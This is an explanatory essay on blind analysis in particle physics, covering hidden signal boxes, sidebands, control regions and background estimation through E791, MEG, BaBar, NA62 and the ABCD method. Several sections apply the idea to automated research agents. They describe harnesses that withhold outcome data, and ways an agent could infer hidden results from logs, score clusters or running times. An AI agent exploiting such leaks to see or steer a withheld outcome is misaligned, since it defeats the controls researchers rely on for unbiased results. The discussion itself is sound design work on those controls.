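# What a blinded analyst may still examine: sidebands, control regions and simulation, and how to apply the rule to automated research agents

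## What blinding hides and what it leaves open

In a blind analysis, researchers settle their method for analysing experimental data before they see the answer it gives. Someone who does not know the answer cannot steer the analysis towards it. Nuclear and particle physicists have used the technique in its modern form since about 1990, and it is now standard in searches for very rare processes. But an analysis involves many choices about which data to trust and how to correct them, and nobody makes those choices well without looking at some data. Every blind analysis therefore needs a rule on what the analysts may examine before they settle their method. Automated research needs the same rule for what an AI system may see before it settles on an analysis.

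### The E791 search

Experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory searched for a decay of the long-lived neutral kaon, an unstable particle, into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, forbids this decay. *Experimental search for the rare decay of the long-lived neutral kaon*, a dissertation from the experiment, points out that a signal would therefore have meant new physics.

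In particle physics, an event is one recorded decay or collision. For each event with a muon and an electron, the E791 physicists computed two quantities. The first, the invariant mass, is the mass the parent particle must have had if it decayed into only that muon and that electron. For a true decay, it is close to the kaon's mass, about 498 MeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). The second, P_T², is the square of the pair's combined momentum at right angles to the kaon beam. A kaon flying along the beam has almost no sideways momentum, so its decay products should have almost none in total. On a plot of the two quantities, true decays would gather in a small patch near the kaon mass and near zero P_T². That patch is the signal region, the part of the data where the effect being sought would appear.

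Background events, which look like the signal but have another cause, can land there too. Most of E791's background came from a common decay of the kaon into a pion, an electron and a neutrino. If the pion turned into a muon in flight, the detector recorded a muon and an electron, just as in the forbidden decay. The neutrinos escape undetected and carry away energy, so most of these events come out at too low a mass. But the shortfall can be as small as about 8.5 MeV, and a slightly mismeasured track can make up the difference.

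Physicists remove background by applying cuts, which are selection requirements such as a minimum track quality. E791 needed many cuts and had to choose a value for each. According to Klein and Roodman's 2005 review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, the group drew a box on the plot around the place where the signal would be and hid the events inside. This box is the hidden region, the data that the analysts withhold from themselves until the method is final. It contains the signal region and is usually somewhat larger. The group then tuned the cuts on events with P_T² above 144 (MeV/c)², which means a sideways momentum above 12 MeV/c. These events form a sideband, which is data next to the hidden region in the same variable, used to estimate the background inside. The sideband is suitable for tuning cuts because background events spread into it but few true decays do.

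A blinded analyst may also examine control regions and simulation. A control region is a separate selection, dominated by one background and nearly free of signal, used to measure that background. Junk and Lyons (2021), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, note that large experiments often use several, each for a different background. Simulation, or Monte Carlo, consists of artificial events generated from a model of the physics and the detector. Searches for unseen decays depend on it because no real examples exist to show what the signal looks like or what share of it the cuts would keep. Analysts can also check their work against a known process that resembles the one they want to find. The E791 dissertation reports 281 decays of the same kaon into two muons, a rare but established process, which is decent evidence that the apparatus could detect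 a two-particle decay.

With the cuts fixed, the group opened the box and counted the events in it. That count was the outcome, the number or comparison that an experiment exists to find, and opening the hidden data to compute it is called unblinding. The box was empty. The collaboration's paper, *Improved upper limit on the branching ratio B (K0L ---> mu+- e-+)* (1993), reports with 90% confidence that fewer than 3.9 in 10¹¹ of these kaons decay to a muon and an electron, or 3.3 in 10¹¹ once earlier data are included. The limit of 3.9 in 10¹¹ corresponds to 2.3 expected events, because an experiment with that expected number would still see none about 10% of the time (e^(−2.3) ≈ 0.10). One expected event therefore corresponds to a rate of about 1.7 in 10¹¹. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, gives the same order of magnitude, one event in 10¹¹ decays, and calls E791 the first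 use of a hidden box that he knows of.

At that sensitivity, a single event in the box might have been the discovery of a forbidden process, and a slight change to one cut might have removed it.

### How a known answer biases an analysis

None of this requires dishonesty. Klein and Roodman describe three ways in which knowing the answer influences the method, and each has a well-known historical example.

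The mildest case concerns the choice of cut values. An experiment is often about equally sensitive over a wide range of values for a cut, so the analyst may pick any of them. But the measured result still varies within that range, because each value admits a slightly different set of events. An analyst who can see the result while choosing will tend to find good reasons for the values that make it look better. In 1984 the Crystal Ball collaboration reported a new particle, the zeta, with a mass of about 8.3 GeV, as a peak in a spectrum of photon energies. Harrison, in *Blind Analysis*, lists the cuts behind it: a minimum angle between the photon and any other particle, some oddly specific limits on how many particles an event could contain, and a set of "tuning" cuts. The collaboration had chosen them while looking at the data. The peak disappeared without the angle cut, and the collaboration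 found no zeta when it analysed a second batch of data blind.

In searches for rare processes, bias comes from inspecting events one at a time, because nearly every event has something odd about it if one looks hard enough. Harrison's example is an event in the signal region that someone drops because one track is two standard deviations away from the value expected for its particle type. Dropping such events makes the limit stricter than the data justify, and finding excuses to keep them can produce a false discovery. Whole blocks of data can be selected in the same way. In the mid-1960s a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, saw the peak of a particle called the A2 split in two, and theorists spent years explaining the split. Later experiments did not find it. In 1971 the group's spokesman disclosed that it had thrown out entire runs in which no split appeared, citing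 "running conditions". Demortier's *Examples of discovery and non-discovery claims and non-claims* quotes the physicist S. J. Lindenbaum, who called this "inadvertent data selection".

The last route for bias is the decision to stop checking. People look for bugs when a number seems wrong and stop when it seems right, so errors that push the result towards the expected value survive. Klein and Roodman think this is probably the most common bias in the field. The classic case they suspect is the speed of light. Four measurements between 1930 and 1940 agreed with one another but were 17 km/s away from the value that physicists later established. Roodman adds that agreement with earlier results or with theory contains no real information about whether a measurement was done correctly. Consistency between subsets of the data and stability when a cut moves do contain such information, and an analyst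 can check both without knowing the answer.

### Ten cuts and a three-sigma signal

Klein and Roodman also calculate how small a bias in the cuts can create a signal. Suppose 2,500 events lie in the region where a signal would show, all of them background. The analyst applies ten cuts in a row, and each keeps 90% of the events on average. The expected number of survivors is

2,500 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 872.

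A count of this size fluctuates by about its square root, and √872 ≈ 29.5. Now suppose the analyst chose each cut with an eye on the plot, so that in this region each one keeps 1% more than its true share, 90.9% of the events instead of 90%. The gains multiply. Since 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105, about 963 events survive, which is 91 more than background should give. The apparent signal is

91 / 29.5 ≈ 3.1 standard deviations,

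or 3.1 sigma, a level that background alone would reach about once in a thousand tries. In general, for N starting events and cuts with true acceptances A_i and biased acceptances A′_i, the apparent significance is

$$S = \left(\prod_i \frac{A'_i}{A_i} - 1\right)\sqrt{N\prod_i A_i}.$$

Klein and Roodman concede that an average bias of 1% per cut is not easy to reach. At the first cut, chance alone moves the number of survivors by about 15 in 2,250, or 0.7%, so the analyst needs a larger-than-typical fluctuation to gain 1%. By the tenth cut the sample is smaller and the chance variation has grown to about 1.1%, which makes 1% easier to find, but the analyst has to gain at all ten cuts. With a bias of 0.5% per cut, the apparent signal falls to 1.5 sigma, too weak to attract much interest. To get the full effect, the analyst has to tune hard, start from an upward fluctuation, or work where the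 count depends steeply on the cut.

The error does generally go in one direction. If physicists retuned their cuts on every dataset while watching the signal region, the average result would be too high, and more experiments would not fix this. The average would be right if they tuned the cuts once and applied them unchanged to many fresh datasets. According to Junk and Lyons, when reviewers find that a group optimised its selection on the data it reports, the group must discard those data for that analysis and use new ones.

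### Four things an experiment can hide

A hidden box is one form of blinding among several. Klein and Roodman sort the methods by what the experimenters keep from themselves:

- The signal events, as in E791. This works when the physicists know in advance where the signal would lie and can estimate the background without looking there.
- The numerical answer. In 1932 Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, which depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist for something close to 340° but not exactly that, and measured the true angle only when he was ready to publish. Until then he could study everything else about his data and still not compute the result.
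- The number of events, which someone can spoil by adding false events or removing real ones in unknown amounts.
- A fraction of the whole dataset, while the analysts develop the method on the remainder.

Dunnington could inspect all his data, but the E791 group could not look at the events that mattered most. They had to work out what those events might be from neighbouring data and simulation.

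### What blinding does not do

Klein and Roodman state that blinding solves only one problem, the influence of the experimenter's expectations. A miscalibrated detector or an unforeseen background will produce the same error whether or not the analysis is blind. Harrison likewise notes that blinding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct result. Blinding also doesn't prevent deliberate cheating. Junk and Lyons remark that it relies on the good faith of collaboration members not to look.

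Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that even this one problem may not exist, and that blinding has real drawbacks. He first challenges the historical evidence. Klein and Roodman had collected past measurements of four quantities and tested whether they scatter around the average accepted at the time or around the modern value. Chi-squared, which measures misfit, should be near the number of independent data points, here about 83. It was 131 against the averages of the day and 250 against the modern values, so the measurements were closer to what people then believed than to the modern values. Golub replies that the big jumps in these histories coincide with big gains in precision, which suggests that new techniques caused them, not psychology. That is a fair reading, and Klein and Roodman allow that shared techniques with shared flaws could produce the pattern.

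Cases in which a group repeated its own work blind are better evidence, but Golub does not discuss them. The zeta is one, and *Blind Analyses*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, describes another. William Fairbank's group had levitated small niobium spheres and reported electric charges of one third of the electron's. Luis Alvarez suggested adding unknown random numbers to the measured charges and removing them only after the analysis was finished. The group did this with new data, and the fractional charges did not reappear. Two cases don't establish how common the problem is, but they are hard to attribute to a change of technique.

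Golub is more persuasive on the drawbacks of blinding. Analysts who cannot look at part of the data cannot notice a fault, or a surprise, that shows up only there. He cites an anecdote that Klein and Roodman tell even though it counts against their own case. A physicist looking for a rare pion decay concentrated on suppressing background because an earlier experiment had set a limit near one in a million. The decay was about a hundred times more common than that, and the signal could have been seen on the first day. Klein and Roodman don't say that the experiment was blind, only that nobody looked. They call the worry serious and answer that full access to a subsample of the data would have caught such a large signal.

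Golub's sharpest charge is that blinding can lead people to publish a mistake knowingly. His example is a group at Irvine that tested the law of gravity and hid the exact mass of one test body from itself until the analysis was done. The group improved the analysis after unblinding but still published the earlier version first. Golub describes this as publishing an analysis known to be wrong, which goes further than the account he relies on, since that account mentions improvements but no error. His worry is still reasonable, because Junk and Lyons say that a procedure is fully blind only if the collaboration accepts the unblinded result without changing any step.

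Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind. If unblinding reveals obvious background that a forgotten cut would have removed, the group may apply the cut, provided that the paper states which selections came after unblinding. Commitment here means the moment after which any change to the analysis must be openly disclosed, and the outcome stays hidden until then.

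### The same problem with a software analyst

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and analyses experiments with little human direction. It works inside a harness, the software that holds the data, runs the agent's code and controls what output the agent sees. Suppose someone asks an agent to test whether one method of training a model beats another. The outcome is the difference between the two methods' scores. An agent that sees this difference after every change to its analysis can use it to decide what to tune, what to exclude and when to stop, as the physicists did.

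A release is anything the harness returns before commitment, including data, plots, summary numbers, pass or fail verdicts, error messages and logs. A leak is any information about the outcome that a release carries. For example, if an agent ran the E791 analysis, the harness might withhold every event in the box but log the total number of events that passed the cuts. The agent could then subtract the number of events it can see from that total to find how many are in the box.

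Any release must therefore help the agent build the analysis, for instance by showing how much background a cut removes or whether a fitting program works. It must also not depend on the hidden events, so that the agent would receive the same release whether the box held ten true decays or none. E791's sideband comes close to meeting both requirements, as long as true decays stay inside the box.

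## Choosing the boundary of the hidden region

Physicists have to set the edges of the hidden box before they look at the surrounding data, and where they set them determines whether true decays stay inside. Klein and Roodman recommend a hidden box for every rare-decay search that meets two conditions.

The first condition is that the physicists know where the signal would appear and what it would look like. For a rare decay of a known particle, the particle's mass fixes the centre of the signal region, and simulated events show how far the detector smears the signal around that centre and how much of it survives the cuts. The second condition is that they can estimate the background inside the box without looking there, ideally by working out what causes the events nearby and extrapolating. They may not use any property of a hidden event in that estimate. If both conditions hold, they can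 calculate the expected signal-to-background ratio for any set of cuts and pick the best set while the box is closed.

A hidden box is the wrong method when physicists need the signal events themselves to check their work. Someone measuring the rate of a common decay has thousands of these events and will want to compare them with the simulation. In a rare-decay search, the box may hold two or three events, too few to show what the signal looks like, so the physicists lose little by hiding them. Klein and Roodman let each experiment decide where to draw the line between these cases.

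### Why the box starts out too large

Physicists first use the simulation to mark a provisional signal region, then hide a somewhat larger area around it. The final signal region may be smaller than the hidden area but never larger.

A wider signal region keeps more of the signal but also admits more background. Physicists don't know the best compromise at the start, because it depends on cuts they have yet to choose. While the hidden region stays closed, they can try any smaller signal region inside it, because they have seen none of the events that the choice would add or remove. Extending the signal region past the hidden region's edge would bring in events they have already seen. If three events lie just beyond that edge, the decision to include them could depend on whether the physicists would like three more events.

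It is harder to decide how much larger the box should be. Loer (2019), in *Blinding Strategies for Dark Matter Searches*, calls the hidden box the gold standard for rare-event searches but describes a tradeoff in choosing its size. A tight box leaves more data visible close to the signal region, where they are most informative about the background inside, while a loose box protects against a signal that is wider than expected or in a slightly different place.

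### How much signal leaks past the edge

Suppose the detector spreads a true signal of 100 events into a Gaussian bell curve with standard deviation σ around a known mass, and the background is flat, with 100 events in every interval of width σ. Within 2σ of that mass there would be about 95 signal events on top of 400 background events. The background count has a standard deviation of √400 = 20, so the excess would be about 4.8 standard deviations, just short of the five that particle physicists conventionally require for a discovery.

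Most of the signal outside the box lies just beyond its edges, so the table covers two strips there, one on each side and each 1σ wide. Together they hold 200 background events, with a fluctuation of about 14.

| Hidden on each side of the centre | Visible signal events, out of 100 | Of these, in the two strips | Signal in the strips ÷ background fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5σ | 13.4 | 12.1 | 0.86 |
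| 2σ | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.30 |
| 3σ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

With the tightest box, the signal raises the count in the strips by almost one standard deviation. That excess is too small to claim as a discovery, but an analyst who tunes cuts on those strips is partly tuning them on the signal. A 3σ box almost completely removes the problem.

These ratios depend on the background. If the background were 1 event per σ instead of 100, the strips beside a 2σ box would hold 2 background events and 4 signal events, and the excess would be easy to see. A search that expects only five signal events, however, would leave an average of 0.23 of them outside the same box.

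There are two reasons to make the box wider. First, many boxes are defined in two variables. If the signal is Gaussian and independent in each, a box extending 2σ on either side of the centre in both variables contains only 0.954² ≈ 91% of it. Second, the signal may not be centred where the analyst expects. If a calibration error shifts it by 1σ in one variable, about 16 of the 100 events fall outside a 2σ range in that variable, nearly all on the same side, compared with about two for a 3σ range.

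A wider hidden region leaves less of the background visible. On a plot that extends 5σ either side of the centre, hiding 1.5σ on each side leaves 700 background events, and hiding 3σ leaves 400. The statistical error on the background level rises from 3.8% to 5%, which is tolerable. A bigger worry is that the physicists must guess the shape of the background across a gap twice as wide. The wider gap also adds to Golub's worry about unseen faults. Loer says that in CDMSlite, a dark matter search, clusters of spurious events suddenly began to appear in the signal region, and that a hidden box would have concealed them.

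### The MEG box

MEG, an experiment at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, looked for the decay of a muon into a positron and a photon, which would be a sign of new physics. *Search for the Lepton Flavour Violating Decay μ+ → e+ γ* (Baldini, Bao and colleagues, 2016) reports the final result, which showed no significant excess. If a muon at rest decayed in this way, the two particles would leave at the same moment in opposite directions, each with an energy of 52.83 MeV. That gives five quantities to test: the two energies, the time difference, and two angles that show how far the pair is from back to back.

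The collaboration used only two of them to define the hidden region, and all five to define the window for the final analysis:

| Quantity | Hidden region | Final analysis window |
|---|---|---|
| Photon energy | 48 to 58 MeV | 48 to 58 MeV |
| Time difference | within 1 ns | within 0.7 ns |
| Positron energy | any | 50 to 56 MeV |
| Polar angle | any | within 50 mrad |
| Azimuthal angle | any | within 75 mrad |

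MEG's resolution on the time difference was 122 picoseconds, so the hidden region extended about eight standard deviations either side of zero, far more than the signal needs by the Gaussian example. The analysis window was also wide, at 5 to 20 times the resolution in each quantity. Baldini and colleagues wanted no risk of losing good events. They could use such a wide window because they fitted the events inside it instead of simply counting them. The fit takes into account how closely each event resembles signal or background, so an event near the edge has little influence either way.

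The physicists defined the hidden region by photon energy and time difference, which left a useful sample of each main background visible. Most of MEG's background came from pairs of a positron and a photon produced by different muons, and such pairs have no preferred time difference. Pairs more than 1 ns apart therefore show this background at the same photon energies as the signal. The rest came from single muons that emitted a positron, a photon and two neutrinos together. These positrons and photons coincide in time, and the physicists could study them at photon energies below 48 MeV. The physicists also used these pairs to align the clocks of the two detectors.

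Each time the software processed the data, it enforced the boundary by diverting events in the box to a stream that the collaboration could not open. Repeating the sorting matters because a new calibration can move an event across the boundary.

### BaBar's nested regions

BaBar, an experiment at the SLAC laboratory in California, used a stricter layout to study a rare decay of the B meson into a kaon, an electron and a positron. Porter, in *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, describes three nested regions on a plot of two variables. One variable is a mass computed using the known beam energy. The other is the difference between the energy of the decay products and the energy a B meson should have.

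The simulated signal is concentrated in the innermost region, called the signal region. The fit region surrounds it and supplies the events for the final fit, and the large sideband lies outside the fit region. While tuning the selection, the physicists could look at real data in the large sideband but nowhere in the fit region. They also had simulation and control samples, including real data that resemble the signal. Porter says the signal region plays no special role in the analysis.

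The physicists had good reason to hide the whole fit region, because the fit finds the strength of the signal by comparing the peak with the background around it. A cut that happened to remove events around the peak would lower the fitted background and so raise the fitted signal. An analyst who could see those events could therefore push the result up without seeing the peak. The same was possible to a lesser degree in MEG, because its fit used background rates from visible sidebands as a constraint.

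BaBar kept collecting data after it had opened its boxes. When it also wanted to improve an analysis, Porter explains, it hid the data again and retuned the selection using variables that nobody had inspected too closely in the blind region. The collaboration considered this safe, but it no longer called the result blind.

### Rules that hide single bins

Hiding a rectangle on one plot is not enough when an analysis combines dozens of variables in a neural network, because any of the network's inputs, or its output, may show some of the signal. CERN GitLab's *Dynamic/Automatic blinding in plotter*, a feature request for plotting software, points out that without automatic blinding, physicists would have to adjust the blinding by hand for every variable. It proposes a rule for histograms, the bar charts in which each bin counts the events in a small range of values.

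CERN GitLab's *Resolve "Dynamic/Automatic blinding in plotter"* records that the developers adopted the rule. For each bin, the software takes the expected signal s and expected background b from simulation, and replaces the real count with zero if s/b or s/√(s+b) exceeds a user-set threshold. The request also proposed hiding every bin with no expected background, in case a signal appears far from everything else.

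Thresholds on s/b and s/√(s+b) can hide different bins. A bin with 100 expected signal events and 10,000 background events has an s/b of only 1%, so a 5% threshold on that ratio would leave it visible. But its s/√(s+b) is 100/√10,100, which means the signal would shift the count by about one standard deviation. Both ratios treat each bin separately, although the signal adds up across bins. Twenty visible bins with an s/√(s+b) of 0.5 each would together carry √20 × 0.5 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations of signal, so a sensible threshold depends on how many bins remain visible.

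A simpler rule hides all data above a fixed network score. CERN GitLab's *Blinding data in potential new signal regions* suggests a cutoff of 0.5 for a group developing networks to define new signal regions. This is partly to keep anyone from judging a network by how well data and simulation agree in the sensitive region.

All these rules rely on the simulated signal. If the real particle has a different mass from the simulated one, the software hides the wrong bins and shows the real signal on the plot. *Sequential SBI for Resonance Searches at the LHC* (2026) illustrates how much can depend on the assumed masses, although it is about the final fit and not blinding. It studies a search with two unknown masses. One of its comparisons uses the ratio of expected signal to background in a grid of 20 by 10 bins. The expected signal changes with each pair of masses, and the simulation covers 234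 parameter points. A safe rule for such a search would have to hide every bin that any plausible pair of masses put over the threshold, which could be much of the grid.

A plot that would unblind one search may be harmless in another. Junk and Lyons note that one group's histogram of a highly specialised classifier score is unlikely to mean much to a group looking for a different signal.

Software can also apply the right rule to some outputs and not to others. LHC physicists often fit their histograms with programs such as HistFitter. *HistFitter software framework for statistical data analysis* (Baak, Besjes and colleagues, 2015) describes the program, which is built around control, validation and signal regions. A validation region lies between the other two, and physicists use it to test the background prediction before they open the signal region. In a similar program, TRExFitter, one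 group had entered the same selection twice, as a signal region and as a validation region. According to the bug report, *Blinding issue in RooStats allRegions histograms*, the program hid the data in the plots of individual regions but showed them in the summary plots and the tables of event counts. MEG's method is safer in this respect, because it removes the events before anyone can plot or count them.

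### When nobody knows where to look

In a search for a particle of unknown mass, the sideband for one possible mass is the signal region for another, so a box that covers every possibility hides the whole spectrum. Loer raises this problem for dark matter, where a 1 GeV particle and a 100 GeV particle would produce signals in very different energy ranges. *A Direct Detection Search for Hidden Sector New Particles* (2021) proposes a search for a particle with a mass anywhere between 3 and 60 MeV. It leaves open whether to use a hidden box or a prescaled subsample, which is a small fraction of the real data that the analysts may study in full.

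Earlier data sometimes narrow the range. In 2011 CMS, one of the two large general-purpose experiments at the LHC, saw a three-sigma excess that might have been the Higgs boson. *Twenty Years of Searching for the Higgs Boson* (2014) reports that CMS therefore hid the region from 110 to 140 GeV in its 2012 data. CMS then used the 2012 data to test the excess it had located in 2011. This works only if physicists can collect a large enough second dataset.

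Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that for many LHC searches the second condition fails as well. His main example is the search for a bump in the combined mass of two jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. Theorists can predict the background to within a few percent, while the data are precise to a few tenths of a percent or better. If a stretch of the spectrum holds a million background events, its statistical fluctuation is 1,000 events. A bump of 5,000 events would then be a five-sigma effect, but a 2% error in the prediction would be 20,000 events. Physicists therefore fit a smooth curve to the spectrum itself, which requires data across the whole range.

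For such cases, Chekanov would let the analysts look at everything, but they would have to use standard selections, unchanged, from teams with no part in the search, and check any bump thoroughly afterwards. He admits that one could call this no blinding at all. But it prevents the biased cuts of the ten-cut example, provided the search needs few selections of its own, as a search in a plain mass spectrum does.

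His historical argument is weaker. He writes that traditional blinding has produced no unexpected discovery beyond the Standard Model in recent decades, but open searches at colliders have not produced an accepted one either. He also concedes that nobody can easily count the false discoveries blinding prevented. Porter's experience at BaBar supports a middle position. The collaboration generally did not blind exploratory work, and it discovered the D*sJ(2317) particle that way. Porter still urges extreme caution, because open exploration has misled many people.

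### Columns, arms and scores

In a machine-learning experiment, the boundary usually divides the columns of a table of results. Suppose the agent comparing two training methods has ten runs of each. Each row is a run, and the columns give the method, the settings, the running time, the training loss (the error on the training data) and the test score. The agent needs both the method and the test score to compare the average test scores, so the harness can prevent the comparison by withholding either column.

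If the agent isn't told which method produced each score, it sees twenty unlabelled scores and can still spot a crashed run or an impossible value. But if one method is much better, the scores form two clumps, and the distance between them is the size of the difference. The scores don't show which method is better, but the running times may reveal it if one method takes twice as long to train.

Even if the harness withholds the test scores, other columns can reveal roughly what they are, much as a signal's tails outside the box can reveal the signal. Training loss may follow the test score closely. Scores on a second set of questions from the same source reveal more, because they measure the same difference again, so they belong inside the boundary with the test scores.

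The harness could also withhold every result from one arm of the comparison, such as the new method. The agent could then debug its scoring code on the ten runs of the older method and measure how much their scores vary. If the standard deviation is 1 point, and the new method varies equally, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45 points. The agent learns how large a difference chance could produce without learning the difference itself, as the second condition for a hidden box requires. But it could still choose a rule for discarding failed runs that happens to lower the older method's average, so someone should set that rule before the agent sees any scores.

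These boundaries work only if the question is definite. The harness can work out which columns to protect when the question is "Does the new method beat the old one on this test?", but not when it is "What improves this model?", because then the answer could be in any column, just as a new particle could be at any mass. For an open question like this, the harness can follow the CMS example by letting the agent explore one batch of runs freely, requiring it to name a specific comparison, and then hiding the scores for that comparison in a fresh batch.

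## Predicting the background from sidebands and control regions

Physicists can't interpret a count of events in the hidden region until they know how many background events to expect there. If the signal would appear as a peak at a known mass, they can predict that number from the sidebands on either side.

### Interpolating across the gap

Suppose two sidebands flank the hidden window, each twice as wide as the window, and the physicists count 400 events in the two combined. The sidebands are four times as wide as the window in total, so if the background is flat, the window should hold a quarter as many events, or 100. A count of 400 fluctuates by about √400 = 20, and a quarter of that is 5, so the prediction is 100 ± 5.

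The physicists then open the window and find 120 events, 20 more than predicted. Even if they knew the background level exactly, the count in the window would fluctuate by √100 = 10. Combining this with the error of 5 on the prediction gives √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2, so the excess is 20 / 11.2 ≈ 1.8 sigma. Background alone would produce an excess at least this large about once in 27 tries.

Wider sidebands reduce the error on the prediction, but each further widening helps less. Sidebands sixteen times as wide as the window would hold about 1,600 events and cut the error to 2.5, but the total uncertainty would only fall from 11.2 to 10.3. The physicists would also need to know the shape of the background over a much wider range.

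The method's weak point is the shape of the background. Physicists have to draw a curve across the window, and more than one curve may fit the data on either side. The table below divides the sidebands into four strips, each as wide as the window, and compares the counts with a flat background and with one that dips slightly in the middle.

| Strip | Observed | Flat curve | Dipping curve |
|---|---|---|---|
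| Outer left | 103 | 100 | 104.8 |
| Inner left | 97 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Hidden window | closed | 100 | 92 |
| Inner right | 98 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Outer right | 102 | 100 | 104.8 |

Each strip's count fluctuates by about 10, so these data cannot distinguish two curves that differ by 5. Chi-squared is 0.26 for the flat curve and 0.22 for the dipping one, so both fit very well. But the dipping curve predicts only 92 events in the window. If the window holds 120, the excess over that prediction is 28 events with a total uncertainty of 10.6, or 2.6 sigma. Background alone would produce an excess this large about once in 230 tries.

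An analyst who already knows about the 120 events can therefore choose either an unremarkable result or an interesting one and defend the choice. Loer lists this as a bias that remains even when a group develops its analysis on a fraction of the data and keeps the rest closed. Physicists have to fix the curve, the sideband range and the fitting procedure before they open the window.

Fixing the curve early does not completely solve the problem. A lower prediction makes any excess look bigger, so an analyst who hopes for a discovery has a motive to prefer the dip even while the window is closed. The curve therefore needs a justification independent of the result, which the physics sometimes supplies. MEG's chance pairs of positrons and photons, for example, have no preferred time difference, so a flat curve in time is the natural choice. Without such an argument, the physicists can leave the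 curvature free in the fit and accept a larger error. For the counts in the table, this fit predicts about 96 ± 10, and the excess is back to 1.8 sigma.

NA62, an experiment at CERN, had to make an assumption of this sort for its largest background. The experiment measures how often a charged kaon decays into a pion, a neutrino and an antineutrino, which the Standard Model predicts will happen less than once in ten billion decays. The detector records the kaon going in and the pion coming out, but the neutrinos escape. The background consists of pions from further up the beam line that the software wrongly pairs with a passing kaon. In a true decay the kaon and pion tracks nearly meet, so the selection requires them to pass within 4 mm of each other.

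To estimate how many stray pions meet that requirement by chance, the collaboration counted events whose tracks missed by more than 4 mm. According to *Observation of the K⁺→π⁺νν̄ decay and measurement of its branching ratio* (2024), there were 51 in the 2021–2022 data. The physicists assumed that the distribution of distances is flat below 12 mm, which gave a factor of 0.20 for scaling the 51 events to the region below 4 mm. On average 73% of such events would also pass the remaining requirements for matching a pion to a kaon. The prediction was therefore

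51 × 0.20 × 0.73 ≈ 7.4 events,

out of a total expected background of 11.0. The physicists checked the flat shape on other samples, where it held within the uncertainties. For the 2023–2024 data they dropped it. Chang (2026), in *New measurement of K⁺→π⁺νν̄ branching ratio at the NA62 experiment*, describes a fit that combines two measured shapes, one for each way of producing a stray pion. That is a better-motivated curve, although the prediction still has an error of roughly a third.

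### Control regions and transfer factors

Many searches have no peak and hence no sidebands on either side of one. Physicists then count the events in a control region and scale that count to the signal region. The scaling ratio is the transfer factor. Baak and colleagues give the usual form, in which the ratio comes from simulation:

$$N_{\text{signal region}}^{\text{predicted}} = N_{\text{control region}}^{\text{observed}} \times \frac{N_{\text{signal region}}^{\text{simulated}}}{N_{\text{control region}}^{\text{simulated}}}$$

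Suppose a simulation puts 500 events of one background in the control region and 50 in the signal region. The transfer factor is then 50/500, or 0.1. If the real control region holds 600 events, physicists predict 60 background events in the signal region instead of the simulated 50. This uses real data to correct the simulation, which underestimated how common the background is.

An error that affects both regions equally cancels in the ratio, so the simulation can have the overall rate wrong by 20% or by a factor of two without changing the prediction. An error in how the simulation divides the background between the two regions would not cancel. A 10% error in the transfer factor would shift this prediction by 6 events, whereas the fluctuation of the 600 events shifts it by only 2.4. Baak and colleagues explain that physicists often use looser cuts for the control region to collect more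 events, provided that this does not add much uncertainty to the ratio. MicroBooNE, a neutrino experiment near Chicago, applies a similar idea to two kinds of neutrino. *Search for an anomalous excess of charged-current νₑ interactions without pions* (Abratenko, An and colleagues, 2021) uses a large sample of muon neutrinos to reduce the uncertainty on the predicted number of electron neutrinos.

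Physicists can also measure the ratio in data. A common kaon decay produces a charged pion and a neutral pion, which turns into two photons. If NA62's detectors miss both photons, the event looks like the rare decay except for its missing mass, the mass the unseen particles must have had, given the kaon and the charged pion. In the common decay, the missing mass should equal the neutral pion's mass, which is outside the signal region, but a measurement error occasionally moves it inside. To find out how often, the physicists selected events in which they had seen both photons and knew what the decay was. For every thousand of these events with a missing mass near the neutral pion's, there were 1.2 in the signal region. They applied that ratio to the corresponding events with no visible photons and predicted 0.76 background events.

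This calculation assumes that the missing mass is distorted equally often whether or not the detectors see the photons. That was only nearly true, because some decays emit a third photon, which distorts the missing mass, and the sample with exactly two photons excludes these decays. The collaboration added 0.07 events to account for them.

### The ABCD method

NA62's calculation is an example of what particle physicists call the ABCD method. It uses two selection variables and no simulation. *ABCDisCo* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard version, in which a cut on each variable divides the events into four regions. The signal should pass both cuts, which puts it in the region called A.

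| | Passes the second cut | Fails the second cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the first cut** | A, hidden | B = 200 |
| **Fails the first cut** | C = 300 | D = 1,500 |

Of the events that fail the first cut, 300 pass the second and 1,500 fail it, a ratio of 0.2. If the two variables are independent for background events, the ratio must be the same among events that pass the first cut. There are 200 of those in B, so A should hold 200 × 0.2 = 40. In general,

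$$N_A = \frac{N_B \, N_C}{N_D}.$$

The relative error on the prediction is √(1/200 + 1/300 + 1/1,500) ≈ 9.5%, which gives 40 ± 4. The smallest of the three control counts contributes the most to this error. *Improvement and generalization of ABCD method with Bayesian inference* (2024) lists this sensitivity to the smallest count among the method's limitations. With a hundredth of the data, the three control regions would hold 2, 3 and 15 events, and the prediction would be 0.4 with an error almost as large.

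The method relies on the two variables being independent. Suppose they are slightly correlated, so that background events that pass the first cut are a little more likely to pass the second. Among those that pass the first cut, the ratio is then 0.25 instead of 0.2, and A holds 50 background events while the method still predicts 40. The false excess of 10 events is only 1.4 sigma, too small to notice. More data would reduce the relative statistical error but not the relative error from the correlation. With ten times the data, the method would predict 400 ± 12 and the physicists would find about 500, a false signal of 4.3 sigma.

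A standard correlation coefficient cannot rule this out, because it measures only linear relationships. Kasieczka and colleagues point out that two variables can have zero linear correlation and still depend on each other. They suggest training neural networks to produce two scores that separate signal from background but are independent of each other. Another approach is to estimate the correlation and correct for it. The "extended ABCD method" described in *Dark sector searches with the CMS experiment* (2024) does this with additional regions between the control regions and the signal region.

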